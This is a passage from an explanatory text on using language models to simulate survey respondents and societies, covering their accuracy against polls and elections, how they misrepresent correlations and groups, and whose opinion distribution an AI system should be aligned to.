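| Shares used for planning | Gap | Respondents per group |
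|---|---|---|
| 64% and 36% | 28 points | about 46 |
| 60% and 40% | 20 points | about 95 |
| 56% and 44% | 12 points | about 270 |

If a model overestimates the real 20-point gap as 28 points, the agency will recruit about 46 people per group and have only an even chance of detecting the gap. If the model underestimates it as 12 points, the agency will pay for nearly three times as many respondents as it needs. Planning for a smaller gap than the model estimates is therefore safer, if the budget allows.

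Before using an estimate this way, the agency should test the model on related questions for which it has survey results from the same groups. The test should include questions on which the groups agree, and check the direction of each gap as well as its size. If the model's gaps are typically off by 8 points, an estimated gap of 28 points is a good reason to ask the question in a survey, provided the gap persists when the agency rewords the prompt or reorders the personal details. An estimated gap of 5 points is smaller than the typical error, so it doesn't establish which group is more supportive.

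A small estimated gap between groups is a poor reason to leave a question out of a survey, because the model may have understated a real difference. If no relevant survey exists to test the model against, the agency can use the estimate to choose what to ask, but it shouldn't publish the estimate or use it to divide money between groups. It should be equally cautious about small groups if a survey exists but its margin of error is larger than the gap.

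## Using language models to simulate respondents and societies

A health agency that can't afford a survey could have a language model answer as each of a thousand described people, then count the replies. Researchers call the result a silicon sample, and they call a simulated version of a particular real person a digital twin. A silicon sample contains a full set of answers for each simulated person, whereas a model that states percentages gives only one set of figures per question. An analyst can therefore look at small groups, see which opinions go together or let the simulated people influence each other. For these uses, the model must do more than get the overall share of each answer right.

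### How a simulated poll works

The procedure copies an ordinary survey:

1. The researcher draws profiles from data about the population, such as census tables or the records of past respondents. One profile might be a 67-year-old woman with a degree who voted in the last election.
2. The researcher puts each profile into a prompt, sometimes with an invented life story or an interview transcript, and adds the question.
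3. The model gives one answer, or the researcher reads the probability it assigns to each possible answer.
4. The researcher weights the profiles to match the population and adds up the answers.

Weighting works as it does in a real survey. Suppose a city draws 100 profiles from each of three age groups and has a model say whether each person supports a new car-free street:

| Age group | Simulated support | Share of the city's adults |
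|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 70% | 20% |
| 35–64 | 50% | 45% |
| 65 and over | 30% | 35% |

Counting the 300 answers equally gives 50% support. Weighting them to match the city's age mix lowers this to 47%, because young adults make up a third of the profiles but only a fifth of the city.

Extra simulated respondents cost little, so a survey can use enough of them to make the random error tiny. When opinion is evenly split, the margin of error is 3.1 points with 1,000 answers and 0.3 points with 100,000. More answers don't reduce the model's own error, however. If the model overstates support by 8 points, the estimate from 100,000 answers will still be about 8 points too high, despite its small margin of error.

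### The case for simulation

A pollster can try several wordings of a question on simulated respondents and fix the confusing ones before paying for interviews. The Ash Center, a research centre at Harvard University, says analysts can also ask questions nobody has posted about, generate more data on groups too small to survey, and have simulated constituents explain their reasoning. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* reports that investors valued Aaru, a company that sells simulated samples, at $1 billion.

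Argyle and colleagues (2023) helped popularize the method. They turned thousands of respondents to the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of voters, into written descriptions and had a model predict each person's vote. According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026), the predictions matched people's actual votes 90% of the time. But the descriptions included party and ideology, which predict most American votes without a language model. The model's training data could also have included information about those elections.

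Park and colleagues (2024) gave their model far more information about each person. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes how they interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulated respondent from each interview. The simulated respondents matched participants' answers to the General Social Survey 85% as often as the participants matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, for example, the simulated respondents would match 68%.

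The long interviews may have made this possible. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compared real answers to 42 questions in 30 European countries with answers simulated from demographic descriptions. The simulated country averages were moderately accurate, but the simulated individuals hardly resembled the people they were based on in any version of the test. Averaging the real results from neighbouring countries predicted the country averages better than the language model did. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026), a *Science News* article, covers a newer study in which digital twins also failed to replicate individuals' views. Agents built from interviews also can't help with groups that nobody has managed to interview.

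Knowing a person's other survey answers helps a model predict their answers on some subjects. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* gave three open models Taiwanese respondents' answers to some questions and had them predict the rest. The models were right 52% of the time, within 6 percentage points of a conventional predictor trained on the same population. Accuracy was 67% for attitudes to political parties but 23% for sovereignty.

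The best results so far come from simulated experiments. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly show people different messages and compare their answers. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 of these experiments from the United States, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond to each message, then calculated the differences between the simulated responses. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation remained high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data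 ended, so memorization is unlikely to explain the result.

Experiments are easier to simulate than polls in one way, because only the difference between groups matters, so an error that is the same in every group cancels out. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects, but that doesn't by itself lower the correlation between predicted and real effects. For example, predictions of 2, 4 and 6 points correlate perfectly with real effects of 1, 2 and 3. In 15 megastudies, which each test many interventions, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A campaign could therefore use the method to choose which of ten messages to test on people, but it shouldn't expect the best one to work as well as the simulation suggests.

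Interactions, which are effects that depend on a second factor, seem harder for language models to predict. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions. For example, a vaccination message might persuade parents but put off everyone else. An agency that wants to tailor messages to groups needs to know about such differences.

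### Tests against polls and elections

Simulated respondents tend to agree with each other too much. In an early critique summarised by Verasight, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that simulated answers varied far less than those of real respondents to the American National Election Studies. The same prompt also gave different results over a three-month period, so another team could repeat the study exactly and get different data.

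If simulated respondents vary less than real people, a researcher who uses them to plan a study can end up recruiting too few participants. Suppose two groups' average ratings of a policy differ by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and people's ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 30. The study needs about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the simulated ratings have a standard deviation of 15, the same calculation gives 98 per group. With 98 real people per group, the study would have less than a 30% chance of detecting the difference.

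In September 2026, Smith and colleagues at Pew Research Center published *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys*, which examined whether digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. They concluded that the simulated surveys estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Another chapter of the same report, *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion*, adds that the simulated respondents made some answers look nearly universal and exaggerated differences between demographic groups.

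Simulated samples can closely match a population's overall answers and still be far off for subgroups. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026) describes an earlier test in which simulated samples came within four points of the population's answers to frequently asked political questions. The errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest.

Questions that are asked often are also the most likely to be discussed in a model's training data. The American midterm elections of November 2026 allowed a cleaner test, because the results didn't exist when the model produced its answers. Verasight forecast 14 competitive Senate races. For each state, it drew 1,000 profiles from a table of 21 million population cells, which it had adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. It had GPT-6-sol estimate the probability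 that each person would vote for each candidate, and finalized the forecasts five weeks before the election.

The main measure was the root-mean-square error in the margin between the two parties. To calculate it, Verasight squared the error in each race, averaged the squares and took the square root, so large misses count more. An 8-point error in the margin means an error of about 4 points in each candidate's share. Against preliminary results, the simulated polls did worse than polling averages from the same day:

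| | Simulated polls | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Correct winners, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |
| Error after removing the average lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |

The last row is the square root of the difference between the squared total error and the squared average lean. About half of the simulated polls' squared error came from leaning the same way in most states.

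Verasight sells surveys of human respondents, so it has a commercial interest in this result. It fixed the forecasts in advance, which limited its chances to influence the outcome, but it also designed the simulation that did worse. The gap is also fairly small. One extra correct winner out of 14 means little, and the real polls weren't especially accurate either. On the other hand, the profiles already reflected the 2024 results, which are a good guide to how a state will vote two years later, so some of the simulation's accuracy may come from the profiles rather than from GPT-6-sol.

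Verasight found that the simulated voters usually got the direction of differences between groups right but made the differences too small, while Pew found that its digital twins made them too large. These findings don't contradict each other, because the two teams used different simulations and asked different questions. But they do mean that an analyst can't correct the simulated differences by adjusting every gap by a standard amount.

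The political lean isn't consistent either. Verasight's simulation leaned towards Republicans, while the one in *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) leaned towards Democrats. It simulated one week of polling for the 2026 House elections. The simulated voters were given biographies, memories of major events and, for some, recent news, then decided in separate steps whether and how to vote. The Democratic margin was 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Compared with simple demographic profiles, the extra detail moved the estimate in the direction of the polling average, but overshot it by 10 points.

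Verasight's simulated voters were least accurate for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, the groups for which a simulation might be most useful. Strong partisans are easier to predict, but a campaign rarely needs a simulation to know how they will vote.

### Which answers belong to the same person

A silicon sample could match every question's answer distribution and still describe an impossible society. Suppose half of the adults in each of three towns support car-free streets, and half support higher parking fees:

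| | Town A | Town B | Town C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support both | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Support only car-free streets | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Support only higher fees | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Support neither | 50% | 25% | 0% |

Suppose three towns are considering the same two measures, and each measure has 50% support in every town. In Town A, half the residents support both measures and the other half oppose both, which creates two opposing camps. In Town B, support for one measure is unrelated to support for the other, so about a quarter of residents hold each combination of views. In Town C, every resident supports exactly one measure and could accept the other in exchange for it. If a council proposes both measures together, half of Town A will fully support the proposal, but nobody in Town C will. Statisticians call the shares of people who hold each combination of answers the joint distribution.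 A simulation that draws each answer separately from its overall share will always produce Town B's pattern, whichever town it is meant to represent.

The towns differ in the correlation between people's answers to the two questions. When both questions split evenly, the correlation equals four times the share of people who support both, minus 1, so it is 1 for Town A, 0 for Town B and −1 for Town C.

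Real people's opinions on unrelated subjects are only loosely connected, and language models connect them too tightly. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, compared three models with Americans' answers to three surveys. In one, 622 people answered 14 questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. These are the simulated figures for that survey as multiples of the human ones:

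| | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between different issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Standard deviation within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

The simulated Americans consistently take their party's position on everything from climate to veterans' hospitals. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three models, has the worst figures in every row. It answered all the questions for each simulated person in a single reply, which may have made the answers more consistent with each other.

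Suppose two proposals each have 50% support, and the real correlation between people's answers is 0.2. By the formula above, 30% of people support both. If a model triples the correlation to 0.6, it forecasts that 40% support both, and the share who support only one falls from 40% to 20%. A council would need the people who support only one to build a coalition across party lines.

Bang and colleagues adjusted each question's totals to match a survey, but the simulated respondents' answers to unrelated questions were still about 1.5 to 2.4 times as correlated as people's. Raising the temperature, telling the model to avoid stereotypes and adding life stories all lowered the correlations, but mainly by making the answers more random.

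Randomness in people's answers weakens the correlations between them. If two stable opinions have a correlation of 0.6, and the correlation between a person's answers on two occasions is 0.5 for each question, the measured correlation will be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A noisy simulation can therefore match the human correlation even though its underlying opinions are twice as strongly correlated. Bang and colleagues checked for this using a survey that most participants had answered twice, ten days apart. With the usual remedies, Qwen's simulated people were only 33% to 59% as consistent as the real ones.

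Their alternative gives each simulated person lasting differences from the party line. Before the model answers, a program randomly assigns the person a level of interest in politics, priorities among values such as tradition and security, and departures from the party's position on particular issues. People with little interest in politics get more departures, in line with research on real voters. The team then makes each person's answers more consistent and adjusts the totals to match published survey percentages.

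On the ten-day survey, this brought Qwen to 95% of human consistency, with correlations between issues close to the human level. It had lower correlation error than other methods at the same consistency, for both open models on all three surveys. The error was still larger than the difference between two samples of real people (1.68 versus 1.10 for Qwen on the ten-day survey). *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* takes a related approach, training one model to predict how common each answer is and another to predict which answers occur together. It also does worse than a second sample of people.

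Pairs of questions don't capture everything about a person, so Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared complete sets of answers to 100 questions. For each real respondent, they found the simulated respondent with the most similar answers. They then took the distance within which 95% of real people had a match, and divided it by the same figure for matches with other real people. A ratio of 1 means that the simulated sample covers the population as well as another human sample would:

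| | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model of answers and correlations | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately from its real share | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Six language models, after matching every question's shares | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |

All six language models did worse than a statistical method that draws each answer separately, ignoring any connection between a person's opinions. The comparison favors the two statistical methods, which were fitted to the same people they were tested on, while the language models were given only demographic details and up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers. Even so, correcting the share of each answer to every question closed only part of the gap. Larger models and longer answer histories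 helped in most tests, but neither was enough to beat the statistical model that included correlations.

The interview-based agents could have the same weakness. According to Kumagae and Kaneko, Park and colleagues warn that agents can predict a person's answers well and still misrepresent how attitudes correlate across the sample.

### When simulated people influence each other

A society also changes as its members talk to, copy and persuade each other, so small errors in simulating who holds which view can have very large effects. In a classic example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, adapted here to a protest against a new parking fee, each of 100 residents will join once a certain number of others have joined. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other, the next two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon all 100 are protesting.

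Now suppose the resident who would join after one other person needs two instead. The first person starts, nobody follows, and the protest ends with one participant. The total variation distance between the two towns is 0.01, far smaller than the error of any simulation in the studies above. A survey of the two towns would almost certainly find no difference.

Errors can also build up over time. If 5% of opponents really change their minds in each round of discussion, about 60% will still be opposed after ten rounds. If 10% of simulated opponents change their minds each round, only 35% will still be opposed, so an error that would be hard to notice in a single conversation changes which side has the majority.

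*Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes an early simulation in which 25 agents shared a virtual town, organised social events and seemed believable to human observers. A later platform, OASIS, ran up to a million agents on imitations of Reddit and X to study how information spreads and groups polarise. Neither believable behaviour nor a large number of agents is evidence that opinions would change the same way among people. If the agents share a tendency to give in, adding more of them does not correct it.

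Random answers are a particular problem here. Bang and colleagues calculate that a simulated panel with the usual remedies for low variation would show about twice as much opinion change over ten days as a real panel, even though nothing had happened to the simulated people. A researcher who let the agents debate between surveys could easily mistake that noise for persuasion. Running the same agents without a debate would reveal the noise.

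Even if a simulation starts from a perfect joint distribution of opinions, it also needs data on who talks to whom and how people respond, which ordinary surveys don't measure. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* illustrates the difficulty, since its title result concerns how agents behave in a network rather than how they answer a questionnaire. The natural test is to start a simulation with a real group's opinions, run it forward, and compare the result with what the group thinks months later.

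### Misrepresenting identity groups

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) object that simulations can misportray identity groups as well as understate the differences within them. A model that answers as a blind person, for instance, may rely on what sighted people have written about blindness. An agency that uses those answers instead of talking to blind people may plan services around sighted people's assumptions.

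Kumagae and Kaneko found both problems in complete sets of answers. Three of the six models produced simulated respondents who clustered around typical real respondents, leaving out unusual ones. On the election survey, the other three produced simulated respondents whose combinations of answers were unusually far from those of any real respondent. Pew's results for Black adults and Republicans suggest that such errors affect some groups more than others.

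Defenders of simulation can reply that ordinary surveys also work badly for small groups and miss many of them altogether. A rough simulation might at least help an official choose what to investigate, by flagging a problem that a national average hides. But an official can't check the simulation of a group that nobody has surveyed, and in Morris and Leff's account the smallest groups had the largest errors.

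Better models might reduce the errors without settling the objection. Members of a group may reasonably want officials to consult them rather than an accurate imitation, because a person can reject the question, raise a problem nobody had thought of or hold the official to a promise. Pew Research Center accepts that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but it similarly regards asking real people as part of the point of polling. The objection is much weaker when an agency tries out a questionnaire on simulated patients and then interviews real ones.

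Simulated opinion can also influence the public. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), the political communication researcher Jennifer Stromer-Galley worries that politicians will ask AI what people think and repeat the answer back to them, so that public debate is based on something artificial. News organisations could do the same. Silver Bulletin points to an Axios report, based on findings from Aaru, that most people trust their own doctors and nurses.

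### Measurement or forecast

Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether polls, simulated or real, are measurements or forecasts. A forecast predicts a countable future outcome, such as the number of ballots for a candidate, while a measurement has to be tied to something quantifiable that already exists. Recht considers language models excellent at prediction, but sees no good reason to believe that we can learn what the public thinks from simulated people.

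In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had models forecast 889 effects from 39 papers whose results first appeared in 2026, after the models' training data ended. The best model's median error was 0.054 standard deviations, which is under 2 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30. The mean error was higher, at 0.093, so some forecasts missed by a lot. The forecasts were still much more accurate than predicting no effect or the average effect of other papers. Vivalt asked the models directly for the size of each effect, so good predictions don't necessarily require simulated participants.

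One reply to Recht is that ordinary polls aren't pure measurements either. Few of the people Pew invites end up answering, and it has to assume that the rest think like similar people who did. Recht makes much the same point, and suggests that pollsters could probably forecast elections from their adjustment models alone. But real respondents can prove the pollster's assumptions wrong. If a scandal changes people's minds this week, a new survey can detect the change, but a model trained last year can't unless somebody puts the news in the prompt and the model correctly predicts how people will react.

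Another reply is to accept that simulated samples are predictions, not measurements, as Verasight describes them in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* Such a prediction is useful if the method has predicted answers to similar questions well. A headline about what "most people think" requires surveying people first.

The harm a wrong prediction could do also matters. In Karpas's interview, the researcher Claudio Novelli describes rules for political parties that want to use simulated focus groups. Novelli would allow them for brainstorming within the party, but not for deciding whether to join an alliance. Novelli also advises against using them to learn how people make sense of politics, since people in a real discussion convey much of their meaning through silences and embarrassment.

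Predictions can also make a real survey cheaper. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study ways to combine them with data from people. The simplest version is:

estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) among the people interviewed

Suppose a model predicts 60% support across 10,000 profiles. The agency interviews 500 randomly chosen people, for whom the model predicted 61% support, and finds that the real figure is 49%. The correction is −12 points, so the estimate is 48%. The interviews remove the model's average error, even if it is large.

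The number of interviews this method saves depends on how well the model predicts individuals' answers. If its predictions have a correlation of r with people's real answers, the best version of the method can cut the interviews needed for the same precision by a fraction of up to r². At a correlation of 0.5, an agency that would have interviewed 1,000 people could interview as few as 750, while at 0.1 it would need at least 990. Accuracy about individuals was negligible in the European study, and at that level the method would save almost no interviews.

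## Whose distribution should count

Interviewing real people can correct a model's estimate, but somebody first has to decide which people to interview. Take an invented city that is considering closing its main street to cars:

| Reference population | Adults | Support for closing the street |
|---|---|---|
| People who live on the street | 2,000 | 70% |
| Local users of the city's chatbot | 20,000 | 66% |
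| Everyone who lives in the city | 100,000 | 54% |
| City residents plus commuters who drive in | 160,000 | 43% |

All four figures are correct. The last is lower because only 25% of the 60,000 commuters support the closure. A better survey or model would make each figure more precise, but it wouldn't show which row the model should match. A model that draws its answers in proportion to a population's shares in effect picks one member at random and repeats that person's view, so choosing a reference population means deciding whose views the model can repeat.

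Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population would be for a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT, and leave the question open. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) found that papers on aligning language technology repeatedly fail to specify their target population. It warns that one society's judgments may then be mistaken for universal ones.

### Users, residents and experts

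A developer's own users are the easiest population to choose, because they read the answers and the company can ask them what they want. But they chose the product, so they aren't a cross-section of any wider population. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than one billion people use standalone AI systems each month, which still leaves out most of the world's adults. Some of those adults will still be affected, for instance when an employer or a benefits office relies on a chatbot's answer about them.

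A user base can also change in response to the model. Suppose 60 of a chatbot's 100 users hold view A and 40 hold view B, and each year a tenth of the remaining B users leave because the chatbot keeps disagreeing with them. After five years, about 24 B users remain and A's share has risen to 72%, although nobody has changed their mind. A company that updated its target distribution every year would record this as a shift in opinion. It would also have to decide whether to count people or conversations, since counting conversations gives someone who starts 50 a day 50 times the weight of someone who starts one.

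The residents of a country are a more stable group, and good surveys of them often exist. They also live under the same laws and pay for the same schools, which is a decent reason to give their views on education spending more weight than foreigners' views. Choosing which country to use is often harder. In the Pew survey described earlier, most Greeks but few Germans said Germany had too much influence in European Union decisions. A Greek citizen living in Munich could reasonably be counted in either population, and the question concerns the whole Union. Wu and Bodhwani add that religious, linguistic and cultural communities often cross national borders, so a national figure can split one community and combine several others.

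Experts are the natural reference population for a question with a correct answer, such as how much a savings account will hold after two years. Even on such questions, a larger and more varied group can help. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) cites research suggesting that voting can settle factual questions well, because a varied group is less likely to miss something important.

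Expertise in a subject doesn't give someone special authority on questions of value. Traffic engineers can estimate how many cars a street closure would push onto other roads, but their training doesn't especially qualify them to judge whether a quieter street is worth ten more minutes of driving. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) is one attempt to combine public will with expert knowledge. Under any such scheme, someone still has to decide which parts of a question are factual and whether the experts consulted about a street should be engineers, doctors or economists.

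### Everyone affected, and the boundary problem

The city could let its residents vote on the street, but to hold a vote on who can vote, it would already need a list of voters. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. One popular answer is to include everyone whose interests the decision affects. Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) finds that this principle includes far more people than it first appears to.

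Who is affected depends on the outcome. Closing the street sends traffic through a suburb that would otherwise be unaffected. If only the people affected by the actual outcome may vote, nobody can draw up the list of voters until the vote is over, so the list has to include everyone whom any of the options might affect. But choosing the options is a decision too. If the council leaves a new railway line off the ballot, it affects every village the line would have served. Goodin concludes from this that virtually everyone in the world should have a say in virtually everything.

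Humanity as a whole is a poor reference population for most particular questions, although it is attractive for a model that people use everywhere because it excludes no one by nationality. India and China would make up about 35% of that population, and hardly anyone in either country has a stake in one city's main street. No survey covers the whole world either. Weighting people by how much is at stake for them would give the city's residents and commuters more influence, but someone would have to measure the stakes, and the two groups would disagree about that too.

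Conitzer and colleagues adopt the wider principle as an ideal. They start from a "stakeholder population" of everyone an AI system will affect, and suggest that developers who can't ask all of them should query a representative subset. They note that small children and non-human animals can't easily state preferences and might need dedicated representatives. The principle concerns interests, whereas an ordinary opinion survey records the preferences people state. For example, a four-year-old has an interest in clean air but isn't counted in any distribution of answers. IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics in Munich, draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) in treating preferences, instructions, interests and values as separate targets for alignment.

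How much the boundary problem matters depends on what the system does. A model that states percentages doesn't need a single population. It can report that 54% of residents and 25% of commuters support the closure, and leave the council to decide how much each figure should count. A system that acts can't leave that decision to someone else. Wojtowicz and colleagues (2026) point out that AI systems increasingly take actions that affect several people who disagree, and one of their test cases is kidney allocation. If the public and the patients on the waiting list would give a kidney to different people, the hospital still has to choose one recipient.

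Gabriel responds to moral disagreement by looking for a fair procedure. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) summarises the task as finding principles that "are widely held to be fair", rather than discovering the true moral theory and programming it into machines. A procedure is fair in this sense if it gives no party an arbitrary advantage, and people who dislike a principle may still accept how the group arrived at it. This is a good standard for choosing a population. It rules out, for example, counting only the commuters because the car lobby paid for the survey. But it doesn't remove the boundary problem, since a principle can only be widely held within some group of people.

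### Counting people equally or counting groups equally

Two analysts can agree on the population and still get different figures if they weight its groups differently. Suppose 90% of people belong to a group in which 30% approve of a policy, and the other 10% belong to a group in which 80% approve:

| Rule | Approval | Weight of one person in the small group, relative to one in the large group |
|---|---|---|
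| Weight groups by population | 35% | 1 |
| Weight the two groups equally | 55% | 9 |
| Weight equally, after splitting the small group in two | 63% | 18 |
| Weight equally, after splitting the large group in two | 47% | 4.5 |

The first row is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 80%. The second is the plain average of 30% and 80%, which turns a clear minority into a majority. The last two rows assume that both halves of a split group have the same approval rate as the whole. Approval rises by 8 points between the second row and the third because an analyst records, say, northern and southern members of the small group separately, even though nobody changes their opinion. The same split doesn't change the result under population weighting.

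Population weighting estimates how common an opinion is, if the groups and their sizes are right. Equal weighting gives the same answer only in special cases. For K groups with population shares w(g) and approval rates p(g), the difference between the two figures is

Σ w(g) p(g) − (1/K) Σ p(g) = K × cov(w, p)

where cov(w, p) is the covariance between a group's size and its approval rate. The two rules agree when size and approval are uncorrelated. In the example the larger group approves less, so the covariance is −0.1 and the population figure is 20 points lower. Errors in the group estimates can still bring equal weights closer to the truth, as they may have done in *Demographic Pluralism*.

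Equal weighting makes sense when the groups themselves have a claim to be heard. International bodies often give each member state one vote, whatever its population. An assistant preparing a town meeting might give each camp the same space because the larger camp is already easy to hear. Someone who cares most about the people a policy treats worst might compare policies by approval in the least favourable group, here 30%, instead of average approval. Wu and Bodhwani regard all of these choices as defensible but ask researchers to say whether they are estimating the human distribution or deliberately transforming it.

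The 55% figure is therefore wrong as a report of what the public thinks, though it may be a reasonable input to a decision. Anyone who uses it should explain why these groups, and not a finer or coarser set, deserve equal weight. Publishing the group figures next to the overall one, as in "35% approve, ranging from 30% to 80% by group", avoids much of the argument because readers can apply a different rule if they prefer.

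### People and answers that never reach the data

No weighting rule can recover the views of people the survey never reached. If a survey covers a share c of the population and finds support p among them, true support could be anywhere from c × p to c × p + (1 − c). If support is 60% among those surveyed, the range is 54% to 64% when 10% of the population is missing, and 35% to 77% when 42% is missing. The range narrows if we assume, as weighting usually does, that missing people think like similar people who answered. That assumption is plausible for someone who was out when the phone rang, but much less so for people in prison, in care homes or without a fixed address.

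Some exclusions are deliberate. Huang and colleagues wanted ordinary Americans to propose rules for a chatbot, but they screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They cited a March 2023 survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it, and assumed that the filter wouldn't bias the sample too much. But that leaves a large part of the public who were probably unfamiliar with the technology and may well have had different worries about it. The team also couldn't balance the sample by race, because the recruitment company's tools didn't allow it.

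Even a good sample can contain very few people from small groups defined by several characteristics at once. Two sexes, four age bands, four levels of education and five religious categories make 160 combinations. A survey of 1,000 people has about six respondents in each on average, and some combinations will have none. Giving every combination equal weight makes the problem worse, because one respondent in a rare group can then count as much as dozens in a common one.

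A common remedy, partial pooling, combines the group's own figure with the overall one:

estimate = λ × group's share + (1 − λ) × overall share

The weight λ on a group's own figure grows with the number of respondents in the group. If 80% of a group's 20 respondents approve, the overall figure is 35% and λ is 0.5, the pooled estimate is about 58%. Pooling reduces random error, but it moves every small group's estimate towards the overall figure, and moves the estimates for the most unusual groups furthest. If the group's true figure is 80%, the pooled estimate understates its difference from the overall figure by half. Wu and Bodhwani accept the technique as long as researchers state its assumptions.

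Whoever writes the answer options also shapes the result. In the 50/30/20 example about car-free streets, suppose the questionnaire offers only "expand" and "keep". If two-thirds of the 30% who want exemptions settle for "expand", the result is a 70/30 split that doesn't show any support for exemptions. A resident who would rather have free buses cannot say so. Ratings of chatbot replies have the same limitation, as Wu and Bodhwani point out.

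Letting participants write the options helps, though somebody still has to edit them. The 1,002 participants in the study by Huang and colleagues submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers reduced to 275 by removing some and merging others. They removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, but also proposals they judged irrelevant, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", on the grounds that the model couldn't do this. The edit was reasonable for their experiment, but it left the public constitution without a position on reporting illegal activity, which a model with access to email can now do.

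### Opinions that change, sometimes because of AI

Survey results go out of date quickly. If support for a policy rises by 2 points a year, a model that exactly matches answers from three years ago understates current support by 6 points. Updating the target fixes this only if researchers can tell why the figures changed. Wu and Bodhwani recommend surveying the same people repeatedly, because researchers can't tell from two surveys of different people whether opinions changed or the mix of respondents did.

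Models can themselves be a cause of the movement. Sorensen and colleagues cite experiments in which advice from language models affected users' later judgments. An earlier example showed that a model which matches opinion exactly leaves the expected shares unchanged, even if some people adopt its answers. A small, consistent error behaves differently. Let x be the current level of support, and suppose that a share a of people adopt the model's answer each year and that the model overstates support by b. Then

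next year's support = (1 − a)x + a(x + b) = x + ab

Suppose, again using an invented figure, that 10% of people adopt the model's answer each year and that the model always overstates support by 5 points. Support then rises by half a point a year, from 50% to 55% after ten years. Each new survey correctly records the higher figure, and a developer who retrains on it will see the same 5-point error every year and no sign that the model caused the trend.

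*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes another feedback loop, through the training data. RLHF encourages assistants to agree with the person they are talking to. This weakens pluralism within the conversation, and the resulting preference data help train the next generation of models. Survey data could have a similar problem if respondents let a chatbot fill in the questionnaire, because a developer would then be matching one model's answers to another's.

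Influence doesn't by itself make an opinion less genuine, since people have always taken views from newspapers, teachers and friends. But it is unusual for one company to affect both people's opinions and the target it later claims to match. The company could check for this influence by giving a random group of survey panelists access to the assistant for a few months and comparing their answers with those of the other panelists. Comparing existing users with non-users would be cheaper but much less informative, since the two groups differ in other ways.

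### Who chooses the population

If nobody openly chooses whose distribution counts, the training process determines it by default. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that RLHF aligns a model with its annotators, whoever they happen to be, and describes research on democratic alignment as seeking legitimate input from the populations a system affects.

Developers are in the best position to act, because they know what their models can do and can change them within weeks. They also have commercial reasons to prefer some answers. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) observes that people often call fitting a model to average preferences "democratic", although it erases differences between groups. It argues that the pressure to make consistent, scalable products will keep favouring such averaging unless institutions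 commit to preserving disagreement.

An elected government has a better claim to speak for a country's residents, and courts and voters can correct it. But a government that jails its critics has no such claim, and even a good government has no mandate over users abroad. Laukkonen and colleagues favour many legitimate centres of oversight over any single institution. With many centres, the same model may give different answers in different places, and somebody has to settle disputes where two centres' authority overlaps.

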